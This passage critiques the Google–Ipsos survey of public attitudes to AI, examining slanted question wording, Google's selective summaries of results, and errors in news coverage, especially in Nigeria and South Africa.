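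The order of the answers can also affect responses. Pew Research Center (2025) swaps the order of "more excited" and "more concerned" between respondents and always puts the middle answer last. The Ipsos topline doesn't show whether Ipsos varied the order in the Google survey.

### Innovation or regulation?

Ipsos asked which was more important: "protecting industries that may be impacted by AI through AI regulation" or "fostering advancements in science, medicine, and other fields through AI innovation". On average, 58% chose innovation and 41% chose regulation.

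The two options are compatible, since a country can regulate AI and still use it to develop medicines. The wording also connects innovation with faster progress in science and medicine, which had the second-highest rating of the eight benefits. It connects regulation with protecting industries, rather than with safety, privacy or children. Someone who wants strict safety rules but doesn't care about protecting industries from competition could reasonably choose innovation.

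Google nevertheless summarised the result as "41% favor regulation". It added that the split was almost the same as the year before, but a slanted question can skew the answers the same way every year.

YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of Americans, has a more neutral question. YouGov asked whether AI should be more regulated or stay as regulated as it is now, among other options, and didn't mention medicine or industries. In total, 71% chose more regulation (41% "much more regulated" and 30% "somewhat more"). In the Google–Ipsos survey, only 44% of Americans chose the statement about regulation, and 53% chose the one about innovation.

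In the same YouGov poll, 48% of respondents trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, compared with 41% of Americans in the Google–Ipsos survey, so YouGov's respondents were not unusually hostile to AI. If both polls describe the same public, at least 24% of Americans (71 + 53 − 100) want more regulation and also chose the innovation statement. Google's summary treats these people as if they didn't favour regulation.

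Other American polls suggest that people want rules for AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans want strict regulation of AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Americans thought the government and businesses weren't doing enough about AI.

### Companies, data and limits on AI

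In a second forced choice, respondents decided whether technology companies were introducing AI "irresponsibly and not considering the consequences" or responsibly, "acknowledging both the potential benefits and potential downsides". This question is fairer than the first, because both statements are about the same companies. But a company could fit the favourable description by acknowledging a danger and doing nothing about it. Neither statement fits well for people who think companies know the risks but are moving too fast.

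The third was about personal data. Respondents could say they were willing to share "more information" with technology companies in return for helpful services, or that they would rather "miss out" on such services than share "my personal information". "Information" sounds more harmless than "personal information", and "miss out" makes refusing sound like a loss. Ipsos didn't offer the option of using AI services that collect little data.

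The table shows the share choosing the answer more favourable to AI companies. The last two columns are plain averages of country results.

| | US | India | South Africa | Nigeria | Six developing countries | 15 high-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation matters more than protecting industries | 53% | 46% | 47% | 71% | 60% | 58% |
| Companies are introducing AI responsibly | 36% | 64% | 63% | 77% | 64% | 54% |
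| Willing to share more information | 26% | 72% | 64% | 83% | 67% | 47% |

Americans rejected the favourable statement about companies by 58% to 36% and the one about data by 69% to 26%, so the wording clearly didn't determine the answers. Apart from translation, the wording was the same in every country, so it probably affects the percentages more than how the countries rank.

Developing and rich countries hardly differed in whether they favored innovation or regulation. India, South Africa and Ireland were the only countries where more people chose regulation than innovation. Most Indian and South African respondents also trusted AI and were excited about it, so enthusiasm for AI doesn't necessarily mean opposition to regulation.

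A fourth question was the most one-sided. Respondents could say either that their country's economy "can benefit from AI" or that their country was limiting AI in ways that would prevent this. Both answers imply that AI would be good for the economy if governments allowed it. But 47% of Americans said in another question that they expected AI to change the economy for the worse. Neither they nor people who thought the limits were too weak had a suitable answer. The US figures add up to only 92%, so about 8% of Americans seem to have skipped the question.

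### What the summaries left out

Google reported that 74% of the public "express confidence in tech companies to oversee AI". That figure includes the 39% of respondents who chose the middle answer, "some confidence". Only 35% had "a lot of" or "total" confidence. Both totals are legitimate, but Google reported only the larger one.

The announcement also misdescribes a question. According to Google, 69% want governments and technology companies to work together to help citizens use public services. That result came from the item "Governments using AI to help citizens access public services", which doesn't mention companies. Google seems to have combined it with a separate item, about AI companies helping governments learn about AI, which had 68% support.

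Google also didn't mention that excitement about AI had fallen. In January 2025, Walker reported that 57% of respondents were more excited than concerned, up from 50% the year before. A year later, Google reported 53% under a heading about familiarity creating optimism. Replacing two countries in the survey can't explain the drop, because excitement in the two that left would have had to average about 93% to lower the overall average by 4 points. Confidence in governments also fell 4 points, from 61% to 57%. Walker had highlighted that figure when it was rising, but the main 2026 announcement doesn't include it.

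Other measures did improve. The share of respondents who thought people like them would probably benefit from AI rose from 54% in 2023 to 67% in 2025. Google's announcement includes some unwelcome results, such as the low excitement in the United States and the even split on whether AI will help or hurt workers. But neither the announcement nor the Ipsos release gives the ratings for any of the eight harms.

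The education post is more selective. Gomes writes that teachers, students and parents see a positive effect on learning "rather than fearing cognitive decline". But people can see a benefit and still fear decline, and concern that AI limits critical thinking averaged 7.3 out of 10 among all respondents, the second-highest rating of the eight harms. Gomes also reports that people outside the United States, Canada and Europe tend to think AI will improve students' results, but omits the American figures of 28% for "improve" and 67% for "worsen".

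### From announcement to headline

Google and Ipsos released the results on 15 January 2026. Axios reported that Americans lagged behind most of the world in using AI, and dev.ua retold the story as a paradox, with Nigerians and Indians ahead of Americans. Much of the apparent paradox arises because in Nigeria and India Ipsos could reach only people who were online, which dev.ua doesn't mention.

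African outlets relied heavily on Google's own material. AI Expo Africa's *Google's study shows how public perceptions on AI have evolved* reprinted the main announcement almost word for word, including the mistaken claim about governments and companies working together. In Nigeria, Umeh and Condia both quoted Taiwo Kola-Ogunlade, Google's spokesman for West Africa. In South Africa, IT-Online and Malinga (2026), in *AI use in SA surges across learning, work, life decisions*, both quoted Kabelo Makwane, Google's country director. Umeh's article and the two South African articles quoted nobody outside Google.

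The clearest error is Umeh's headline claim that 93% of Nigerians use AI to master complex topics. The 93% is a share of Nigerian AI users, since only 88% of respondents had used any AI tool. The correct share of respondents is 78% or 82%, depending on which question defines a user (93% × 84% or 93% × 88%). If 55% of Nigerian adults are online and nobody offline uses AI, the share of all Nigerian adults is about 43% to 45%.

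The mistake may have begun with Google's Nigerian announcement, which treated other percentages of users the same way. It was avoidable, since Google's main announcement gives the equivalent global figure as 74% "of users". WeeTracker's *AI Is Eating Nigeria Faster Than Expected Amid Comforts And Concerns* (2026) correctly gives "93% of users", but repeats the confusion between 84% and 88% for chatbot use.

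Malinga made the same kind of error, reporting that 86% of South African "respondents" said AI helped them learn. The correct share of respondents is 60% to 62%. Malinga also called the rise in South African chatbot use since 2023 "a 25% increase", but use rose by 25 percentage points, from 45% to 70%, which is a 56% increase. iAfrica reported the rise correctly.

IT-Online reported that South Africans were "split" on regulation, with 53% for protecting industries through regulation and 47% for innovation. It didn't give the global result, which favoured innovation. "Split" is a fair word for a six-point gap, but when Americans favoured innovation by 53% to 44% in the previous wave, Walker counted them as part of a worldwide preference for it.

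### The survey in public debate

Google used the survey most directly in a policy argument. Walker wrote in January 2025 that "pro-innovation sentiment prevails" and that people preferred support for AI advances to "restrictive regulations". Walker added the word "restrictive" when describing the result. By Walker's account, the question was about protecting industries through regulation.

Google and Ipsos went further in the foreword to the full report on that wave, writing that the public no longer advised leaders "to proceed with caution" and now wanted governments and AI companies to work together. But Google had reported after the first wave that respondents already wanted governments and technology companies to oversee AI together, and that "cautious" was among the words they chose most often for how to integrate AI into society.

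Search Engine Journal reported that critics including Nate Hake, founder of the travel website Travel Lemming, accused Google of overlooking problems when it presented the survey's second wave. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a paper on the use of surveys in AI, cites the first wave as an example of the surveys AI companies use, often on the assumption that they can capture diverse perspectives.

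WeeTracker accepted the Nigerian figures but interpreted them less positively. It worried that Nigerians were trusting AI before understanding it, because 94% had confidence in technology companies but only 27% said they knew "a lot" about AI. However, 27% is almost twice the 21-country average of 14%, and only India and the United Arab Emirates had higher figures. WeeTracker also reported that 35% of Nigerians believed government limits were holding back the economic benefits of AI. That figure comes from the question that gave respondents no way to say the limits were too weak.
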